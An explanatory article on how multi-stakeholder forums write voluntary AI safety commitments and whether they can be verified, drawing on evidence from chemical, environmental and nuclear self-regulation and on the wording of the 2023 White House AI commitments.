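# How multi-stakeholder forums write voluntary AI safety standards, and whether anyone can verify them

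## What the forums are and what makes a commitment verifiable

Many of AI companies' safety commitments come from multi-stakeholder forums. These are summits, consortia and committees in which at least two of four groups (companies, governments, researchers and civil society) agree on a shared text. The texts cover topics such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding its weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) and telling the public what the model can and cannot do. Most are voluntary, meaning that no law requires companies to follow them. Lawyers call such voluntary texts "soft law". *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a survey by Marchant and Gutierrez that covered more than 600 soft-law programmes for AI, and a dataset by Faveri and Marchant that lists more than 1,400 AI standards from four organisations.

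### Four kinds of forum

Who convenes a forum largely determines what comes out of it.

Governments hold summits where pledges are announced. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced promises from 16 companies. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies sign a pledge by name, so readers at least know who made it.

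Companies convene industry consortia, which usually produce best-practice papers. One is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon when Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. A group made up only of companies is "multi-stakeholder" only in a loose sense, but it is relevant here because summit pledges refer to "best practices", which someone has to write.

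Open consortia and public-comment processes let outsiders propose or criticise text, and they produce drafts and benchmarks (tests that score different models on the same tasks). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, took public comments on successive drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework.

Formal standards bodies are those that adopt standards by a fixed consensus procedure. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. A US statute of 2004, quoted in Competition Policy International (2019), reserves the name "standards development organization" for groups whose procedures include "openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process, and consensus". A group that meets this definition escapes the harshest rule of US antitrust law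 while it develops standards. In 2019 the US Department of Justice intervened in a lawsuit against AMTSO, a group that writes standards for testing anti-malware software. It urged the court not to dismiss the antitrust claim, because whether AMTSO met the definition was an open question of fact. Many consortia would struggle to meet it, since their procedures seldom provide fully for balance or appeals.

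### Principles, best practices, standards and commitments

People often use "principle", "best practice", "standard" and "commitment" interchangeably, which muddles arguments about whether a company kept its word. "AI should be safe" is a principle because it states a value without specifying an action. "Ask outside experts to try to make the model misbehave before you release it" is a best practice, a method that a forum recommends, usually without a way to check whether anyone has followed it. A standard would specify what the test plan must contain, which records the tester must keep and what result counts as a pass. A commitment is a public promise by a named organisation to do something, such as "from March, our company will have outside experts test every new model".

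The official definition of a standard is narrower than ordinary usage. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, requires consensus, approval by a recognised body, and rules meant for "common and repeated use". In AI policy, "voluntary standard" usually covers any written, shared specification that no law requires anyone to follow, whoever approved it. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's national standards body, groups standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations as "normative documents", which provide rules or guidelines for activities.

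That list rightly omits commitments. A voluntary standard binds nobody until someone commits to following it, and a commitment must specify an act or a text to have any content. One document often contains both. The Seoul signatories, for instance, affirmed that they would "implement current best practices". How far anyone can verify such a commitment depends on how precisely the practices are defined.

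### Why governments have relied on voluntary texts

A voluntary text is quick to write, and *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), an introductory primer, says voluntary codes are also flexible, take effect immediately and can be amended quickly. These traits help when the technology changes within months. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) says informal agreements are easier to negotiate, suit parties who face a lot of uncertainty, and remain possible when there is no consensus for a binding law. They are also the only instrument that companies and other non-state actors can use directly to order their dealings with one another. But the paper adds that soft law suits parties who "insist on avoiding formal transparency mechanisms" because they want closer control of information, which is a concern for anyone trying to verify a voluntary promise.

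Legislation was also scarce. The companies that signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Lawmakers had a reason to hesitate, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench a rule that does not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. The report found that most risk management was still voluntary, with the EU, South Korea and California among the few jurisdictions that had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) cites a 2021 forecast by Gutierrez and Marchant that soft law would dominate AI governance "for the foreseeable future", and that forecast has largely held so far.

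Fear of losing a technological lead has also helped keep participation voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order letting the US government vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before their release, if their developers agree. Newsday (2026) reported that less than two weeks earlier he had postponed a signing ceremony over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's lead.

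This flexibility weakens accountability. Wang and colleagues point out that without penalties or monitoring, a company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or do it in a way that nobody can check. Its signature may still create the illusion of significant action. The 2021 primer adds that internal guidance has often been used to argue that laws are unnecessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of expert opinion, holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for using them.

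### From principles to claims that someone can check

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published principles, but outsiders had no good way of telling whether anyone lived up to them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed moving the discussion from principles to "verifiable claims". It defines these as falsifiable statements, and people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely they are to be true. A verifiable claim must be precise enough that some observation would count against it. It does not have to be proved with certainty, and the paper distinguishes its loose sense of "verify" from formal verification, which in computer science means mathematical proof. The paper draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround flying rather than on a manufacturer's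 advertised concern for safety.

The report is itself a multi-stakeholder text, with 59 authors from 30 institutions, including OpenAI, Google's research groups, universities and think tanks. It grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Specialists drafted the parts they knew, and five lead authors ran the writing and editing. According to a note on the first page, most authors' names do not imply agreement with everything in the report, so the author list is poor evidence of who wrote or agrees with any given sentence. An appendix describes gaps in representation: women made up less than a third of the workshop, and the authors wished for more people of colour, people from low-income communities and people with disabilities, and for a wider spread of countries and political views.

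Brundage and colleagues give sample claims that vary in how easily they can be checked. If a company says "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", a checker can compare its practice with those protocols. "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" provides no specific standard to check against. They observe that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess with the limited information that companies make public.

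For complicated claims, they borrow a method from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. The claim is the assertion. The evidence might be test results, design records or past experience. The argument is the reasoning that connects them, and people skip it most easily. Suppose a company produces a log of 500 test runs to support the claim that it tested a model for hacking skills. The log supports the claim only if the runs exercised those skills and the company ran them on the model it later released.

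Promises about conduct raise a further difficulty, because the evidence may exist and never leave the building. Four questions cover the ground:

1. Is the promise specific? Two people who disagree about the company should be able to agree on what would break the promise.
2. Does keeping it leave evidence, such as a dated document, a log or a signed record?
3. Can someone independent see that evidence?
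4. Does that person's finding become public?

A commitment is verifiable to the extent that the answers to these questions are yes. The answer can be yes to one and no to another. For example, an outside reviewer may see everything inside a company and disclose none of it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives options for disclosure that range from none to a detailed report. Drafters can settle much of this in advance. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show completion, and that companies publish an account of what they did, for example six months after signing.

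A company might promise, "We test our models responsibly." The word "responsibly" is too vague to check, since a firm that spent one afternoon on testing and a firm that spent three months could both make this promise in good faith. Even if test records exist and an auditor reads them and publishes an opinion, the company could reply that it defines the word differently. The promise fails the first question, so it can't be verified even with good answers to the other three.

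The promise "We will publish a test report for each model on its release day" is easy to verify because it specifies what will be published, for which models and when. If a major model came out on Monday and its report on Friday, anyone with an internet connection could see the breach without an auditor, and a journalist or a rival could publicize it the same day. A company could still dispute edge cases by arguing that a minor update is not a new model, or that a limited launch to a few customers is not a release, so a careful drafter would define both terms.

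The promise also requires little. A company could satisfy its wording with two pages on trivial tests, or with a polished account of tests it never ran.

### Whether a document exists and whether a company follows it

The same gap exists in the most important documents in this field, the safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches them. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with such a framework in May 2025. A web search can confirm that number, but it is much harder to find out whether the companies do what their frameworks require, which Homewood and colleagues call compliance. A company can comply fully and still fall short on what they call adequacy, which is whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to contain the risk.

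Public documents cannot establish whether a company keeps its commitments, because they mostly record how it intends to govern itself. Homewood and colleagues conclude that a review based only on public material, organisation charts, board minutes and similar high-level sources gives limited assurance, and that internal process records, staff interviews and system logs give better evidence of what the company actually does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described outside assessments of compliance as limited, partly because most frameworks were recent and no standardised external audits existed.

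A company's silence is also hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House commitments, they gave a zero wherever they could not find sufficient public documentation. A zero could therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and security teams have a legitimate reason not to describe their defences.

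### Verification and enforcement

Verification establishes whether someone kept a promise, while enforcement penalizes them for breaking it. Brundage and colleagues explain that some arms control treaties include verification regimes that help states see whether others comply, but no authority above the states can punish a cheat. The other parties have to respond themselves, by imposing sanctions, using force or developing the weapon too. Bashar al-Assad's government used chemical weapons in Syria despite worldwide condemnation and, in their judgement, suffered minimal consequences. Better inspection would not have created a penalty. Conversely, a law with heavy fines achieves little if the regulator never sees the evidence of a breach.

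Voluntary standards can carry legal obligations. Brundage and colleagues cite the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which requires companies holding patents essential to its standards to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A company that refuses may face a claim for breach of contract and an antitrust case.

The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 has no such backing, and a company that breaks it faces no fine. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls it "morally binding", with scope for federal legislation later. The audits could still make the companies' promises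 verifiable if the auditors are independent, see more than policy documents and publish what they find.

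## What theory and older industries show about voluntary standards

Chemical makers, forestry companies and nuclear operators wrote voluntary standards long before AI companies did. Researchers have compared companies that signed up to such standards with companies that didn't, mostly on pollution, because governments make many factories report their emissions. The results help show when a voluntary standard changes what a company does.

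### Why competitors write a standard together

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, while the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Industry polls found that unless people lived within a few miles of a plant, they did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the industry's main trade body, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt.

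King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe an industry's reputation as a commons, which all firms use and any firm can damage. Unlike overfishing, which directly hurts the fishermen, pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through its reputation. A trade association can therefore serve its members by improving public perception without reducing pollution.

Large, well-known companies have the most reputation to protect, so one like DuPont may gain from joining a voluntary code even if it expects smaller rivals to contribute nothing. In a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, Nash observes that these codes have appeared only in industries that citizens and governments consider untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

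A second motive is to head off regulation. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, describes a "preemption" view, in which business associations set up programmes to persuade people that no new law is needed. Governments sometimes do this too, as when George W. Bush's administration launched voluntary climate programmes in place of mandatory rules. Pre-emption cannot be the whole explanation, since campaign groups that often criticise companies have also founded programmes in forestry and fishing. Potoski and Prakash also argue that founders' motives matter less than results, because a programme that began as a way to avoid a law may later become serious.

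Shared standards can also save money. Members swap methods, buyers can rely on a label without investigating every supplier, and exporters face fewer clashing national requirements. Regulators may treat members more leniently. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promised no favours to firms that joined its 33/50 programme, which asked them to cut releases of certain chemicals. Yet Potoski and Prakash cite a study by Innes and Sam in which inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for non-participants.

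### Clubs, badges and the incentive to skip

Economists call something a "club good" if its owner can exclude people from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A toll bridge is an example until it gets crowded. Potoski and Prakash apply the idea to voluntary programmes. Members bear the cost of producing a public benefit, such as cleaner air, and in return may use the programme's name as a badge. The name is a club good because non-members may not display it and one member's use takes nothing from the others.

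A company could instead announce its own good conduct, but outsiders would struggle to check the claim and the company could quietly drop the policy. A collective rule is harder for one firm to change. The badge is credible only if the programme has demanding standards and a way to enforce them. Potoski and Prakash call the enforcement mechanisms "swords" and list three: outside audits, disclosure of information and sanctions.

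Fewer firms will join a programme with demanding standards. A lax programme recruits easily but changes little, and if every firm in an industry belongs, membership no longer identifies the better ones. Some programmes deal with this by offering grades. LEED, a US programme for green buildings, awards Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum ratings. Generous rewards do not necessarily attract more members. Nash's *Government Clubs* reports that the government programmes offering the largest regulatory benefits tend to have the fewest members, and links this to the programmes' design.

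Without checks, every member has a financial reason to display the standard's badge and skip the work. Suppose that following the standard costs a firm 3 units of money and the badge is worth 5. A firm that follows the standard gains 2, while a firm that displays the badge without doing the work gains 5, whatever the other members do.

Now suppose a check catches a skipping firm with probability *p*, and the firm then loses the badge. Skipping is worth 5(1 − *p*) on average. Following is worth more than skipping only when 2 is greater than 5(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed 0.6.

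| Chance that a check catches a skipper | Value of following | Average value of skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 |

Without fines, a firm does better by following a standard only if the chance of being caught skipping it exceeds the cost of following it divided by the value of the badge. If the badge is worth 5 and following costs 3, the chance of detection, *p*, must exceed 0.6. Penalties can make up for weaker checks. If a firm that fails the check also pays a fine of 5, skipping is worth 5 − 10*p*, and a detection rate just above 0.3 is enough. Trade associations often cannot impose such a fine, because antitrust rules limit how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

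The model simplifies by fixing the badge's value at 5, although that value depends on what outsiders believe about the members. If a scandal cuts the value to 4, the required detection rate rises to 0.75. If the value falls below 3, following the standard costs more than the badge is worth, so even perfect checks cannot make honest membership worthwhile.

Suppose checks also wrongly fail an honest firm with probability *q*. Following the standard is then worth 5(1 − *q*) − 3, which beats skipping it only if *p* − *q* exceeds 0.6. An inspection that catches 80% of skippers but also fails 30% of honest firms is not accurate enough, because *p* − *q* is only 0.5.

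The model also assumes that firms skip requirements because they gain from doing so. Potoski and Prakash discuss two other explanations. The sociological one is that firms in the same industry share norms and can shame or teach one another into good behaviour. The other is that some firms, especially small ones, lack the skills or information to comply, and so need training more than punishment. Members also can't count on being rewarded. Customers may leave it to other customers to pay extra for good conduct, and investors may punish a firm for staying out without rewarding it for joining.

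Finally, the example treats all firms as alike, but those with the worst records may want the badge most because they have the most to hide. Economists call this adverse selection. A programme can easily also suffer from free-riding, a separate problem in which a member enjoys the shared reputation and leaves the work to others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which weakens each firm's reason to do its part.

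### A standard without outside checks

Responsible Care was a large-scale test of these ideas. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, which specified what companies had to do but not what they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each firm decide how much. King and Lenox note that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

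Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but by the time of the study it had expelled none for failing to meet the requirements.

In the worked example's terms, the detection rate was close to zero, but informal pressure might still have worked. The association held thousands of meetings a year where leading firms could embarrass laggards or show them better methods. King and Lenox therefore tested opposing predictions: that members would clean up faster than non-members, or more slowly.

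King and Lenox used data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which US plants above a certain size must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

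Large and well-known firms were more likely to belong, as the reputation motive predicts. Firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to belong, as adverse selection predicts. However, King and Lenox did not find that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the main models, but not when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics. That stricter model relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were fairly confident that the programme had not sped up members' progress, but more cautious about saying it had slowed that progress.

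They also found that the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before while members kept to their old pace, so Responsible Care may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) returned to the question in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. They wanted to separate the effect of membership in Responsible Care from the kinds of firm that chose it. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study, illustrates one of their methods with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for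 the whole company. Its plant in Louisiana then enters the programme too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The researchers can use such cases to estimate how membership affects a plant, provided that cleaner technology does not also spread from one plant to the other.

They found that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference was equivalent to roughly four years of the average decline. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, found no average difference in pollution per employee between members' and non-members' plants, and found a 7–9% increase in air pollution only in some of its calculations. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution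 on average.

The same programme seems to have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* and found that participation reduced accidents. A plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and workforce, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. A voluntary code may work better where it helps firms do something already in their financial interest.

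The chemical industry later added outside checks. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Every participant had to obtain independent certification from 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore limit their warning to programmes like the pre-2002 version and to industries without independent certifiers.

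### A standard with outside audits

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard from the same organisation that later published ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. It too regulates process. A facility must review its environmental practices, carry out a plan, assign responsibility and correct problems, but the standard sets no limit on how much it pollutes. ISO 14001 differs from early Responsible Care mainly in its auditing. Firms may declare themselves compliant, but ISO strongly encourages them to hire an outside auditor, and certified sites are audited again every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility.

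Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), compared 3,709 US facilities subject to clean-air rules, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking those rules. Because firms choose whether to seek certification, they modelled that choice and adjusted for it, as well as for each facility's record in 1995 and 1996. They estimated that certification cut time out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

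The unadjusted gap is much smaller. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the statistical correction for differences between the facilities that joined and those that didn't. The raw figures are also slightly inconsistent. The paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which cannot be right if the 96% of facilities that were uncertified averaged 12.5%.

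Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that other programmes the same facilities had joined may explain some of the effect. They suggest that audits deter deliberate breaches while the management system fixes those caused by ignorance, but they had no direct evidence of either. They measured compliance with laws that inspectors were already enforcing, and do not claim that ISO 14001 would work as well if those laws were weaker.

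Results for other programmes vary. In a 2013 review, Potoski and Prakash report modest environmental gains from ISO 14001 in countries including Japan, Israel and India. Sustainable Slopes, run by the US ski industry, had no discernible effect. India's Green Rating Project led the largest and dirtiest pulp and paper mills to improve, but not the cleanest. Khanna and Damon found that releases of the chemicals targeted by the EPA's 33/50 programme fell significantly. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), some researchers consider such programmes quite effective, while others are equally convinced that they are useless or even harmful.

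In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, one of the two researchers behind the first Responsible Care study, later described three features that the more effective programmes share. Campaign groups or the threat of regulation put pressure on members. Someone impartial, often a third party, evaluates compliance. Members also have a forum where people can negotiate new rules as circumstances change.

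### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Hiring an outside auditor does not guarantee an honest report. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

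Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. They randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
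2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

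Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings sat just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

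Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Responsible Care or ISO 14001 studies provide. But Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if auditors were paid more but not rechecked, they could take the money and still accept a bribe. If they were rechecked but not randomly assigned, they could still win business through a reputation for leniency.

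The experiment also took place within a compulsory system, where a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. The results show how to get more truthful audits and that plants respond when a truthful report can lead to a penalty, but not that they would respond if only a badge were at stake. The auditors that six AI companies agreed to hire under their White House accord will face the same conflict of interest if the companies choose and pay them.

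### Peer inspection with a regulator behind it

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a peer-based body that inspects members' plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, who draw on his work, explain why INPO might have succeeded where Responsible Care did not.

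INPO had fewer members to watch, and government regulation limited economic competition among them, so they had less to gain by cutting corners. A bad peer review could also lead to action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice chose to disclose its assessment of a plant to the commission. The commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

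The evidence for INPO's success comes from a case study with no comparison group of similar operators outside the institute, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from peer inspection and how much from the regulator or the operators' own fear of another accident. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in the verdict. In their view, regulators, independent certifiers, campaign groups and the press could all fill that role.

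### Forums that include campaigners

Only companies governed early Responsible Care and INPO. Many other forums also include campaign groups in their decisions, and these groups might be expected to act as watchdogs. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 international initiatives of this kind, which set standards on matters such as labour conditions, forestry, mining and online privacy and together involved over 10,000 companies and more than 50 governments. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of a project at Harvard Law School, based its conclusions on a decade of work, including hundreds of interviews and more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' rules and policies.

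Almost all the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their governing bodies gave seats to both companies and civil society groups. Only 13% of those bodies included the people the standards were supposed to protect, such as farm workers or residents near mines. Campaign groups had less money and staff than the companies and usually needed the companies' agreement to pass a major reform.

Oversight of members was weak. Most initiatives required no unannounced audits, and only half of those that MSI Integrity reviewed for monitoring published their reports online. Of the 18 that could discipline members, 11 listed the companies they had suspended or expelled. Almost a third of the initiatives had no procedure for victims to complain to the initiative itself.

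In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect. Many counted audited factories or participating countries instead. MSI Integrity concluded that the "grand experiment" had failed as a way to protect human rights, and that governments should treat the existence of such an initiative as a sign that regulation is missing. It still considered the forums useful for building trust, experimenting and exchanging knowledge.

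MSI Integrity's review is evidence about how the initiatives are built and what they can demonstrate. MSI Integrity did not compare the conduct of member companies with that of similar non-members, so its review cannot show that the forums changed nothing. The organization also blames the failure partly on the corporate form and campaigns for businesses owned by workers and communities, but its figures on audits and disclosure are useful whether or not one shares that view.

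### How far the results carry over to AI

The pollution studies were possible because US law required plants to report emissions chemical by chemical. King and Lenox write that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers have no equivalent of tonnes emitted. They can count tests run, reports published or security incidents, but none of these measures how much danger a released model creates.

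Even with chemical data, King and Lenox had to make some debatable choices. Their toxicity weights had a correlation of only 0.43 with a newer set from the EPA and 0.13 with a scheme from Purdue University. Their findings held when they used the Purdue weights. With AI, experts would have to agree on what to weigh before they could choose weights.

The small number of AI companies is another obstacle to measuring whether voluntary standards work. The Responsible Care studies compared participants with non-participants across well over a thousand firms, but only sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments and six signed the White House accord. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join a programme at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. If all the leading AI developers publish safety frameworks in the same year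 and their models then become safer, researchers will struggle to tell whether the frameworks were the cause.

Waiting for accidents will not settle the matter either. King and Lenox did not use chemical accidents as a measure because they were too rare to be informative about a particular firm. The worst outcomes that AI safety frameworks address, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, should be rarer still. King and Lenox also had more than six years of data from after Responsible Care began. An equally long follow-up of the Seoul commitments would run until 2030, and the models and companies may have changed completely by then.

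INPO is only a partial model for AI. AI has a similarly small group of leading companies, but they compete fiercely, and no US regulator has the NRC's established power to license and shut down what they build, so a peer inspector would have less to threaten them with. Companies with ISO 14001 certificates were likewise subject to government inspection, while most AI safety practices remain voluntary.

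The lessons about incentives apply more easily to AI because they do not depend on the unit of measurement. An auditor who relies on a company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, whether the audit covers sulphur dioxide or a language model. AI companies could adopt random assignment of auditors and payment from a common fund without settling how to measure risk. Rechecking would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same chimney with the same equipment and compare its reading with the auditor's. Two teams testing an AI model for dangerous abilities may get different results because one wrote better prompts, gave the model better tools or spent longer testing. Until competent teams can reproduce each other's results, rechecks may lead to penalties for honest auditors or fail to catch careless ones.

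## What companies promised at summits and at the White House

Between July 2023 and December 2026, AI companies made safety promises at events that governments convened at the White House, in Seoul and in New Delhi. The promises differ in subject and precision, and small differences in wording determine whether an outsider could detect a company breaking one.

### The White House commitments of 2023

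On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to a list of commitments on AI. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the eight that joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

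Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House chief of staff Jeff Zients convened the second group, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The published list of commitments names no drafter, and the official word "secured" doesn't show whether officials or company lawyers wrote a given clause.

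The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* sets out eight promises:

1. Red-team new models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave, with help from independent experts. The tests should cover weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias, among other things.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments, and create or join a forum that develops shared standards.
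3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop ways for users to tell whether audio or video is AI-generated, such as watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it fails and how it should be used.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

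The sixth promise, to publish reports on new models, is the easiest to check because anyone can see whether a report exists and has the required contents. Each report must include the safety evaluations, the important limitations, the effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests. But the promise sets no publication date, so a report that appears three months after its model does not clearly break it. Companies may also leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if they think publishing them would be irresponsible.

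The third promise, also fairly specific, is to give access to the weights only to staff whose jobs require it. An auditor could check this by comparing a list of those staff with the access records, but the text gives no auditor the right to do so.

Other clauses are almost impossible to break. A company must watermark output from covered systems it introduces after developing its watermarking technology, but the text sets no deadline for developing it. The eighth promise is to support research on society's greatest challenges, which any large AI company could claim to be doing.

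A scope clause narrows the list further. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models "overall more powerful" than the company's own most advanced current model. The clause therefore excludes a smaller, cheaper version of the company's best model, even if a hundred million people use it. A company could also dispute whether a model that codes better but writes worse than its predecessor is more powerful overall.

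Some of the commitments call for outside scrutiny of commercial systems. AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments do not specify who will audit the systems or hold the companies to account.

The 2023 list still applies by its own terms. The companies intended it to last until regulation replaced it, and Congress has passed no law on the same issues. The text does not limit the list to Biden's presidency.

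For the second promise, the White House had asked companies to find or create a body to write best practices. Within a week of the July announcement, four of the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the Frontier Model Forum, which they controlled.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Companies attended, and several published their safety policies at the UK's request, but the declaration was a statement by governments and contained no company promises that outsiders could check.

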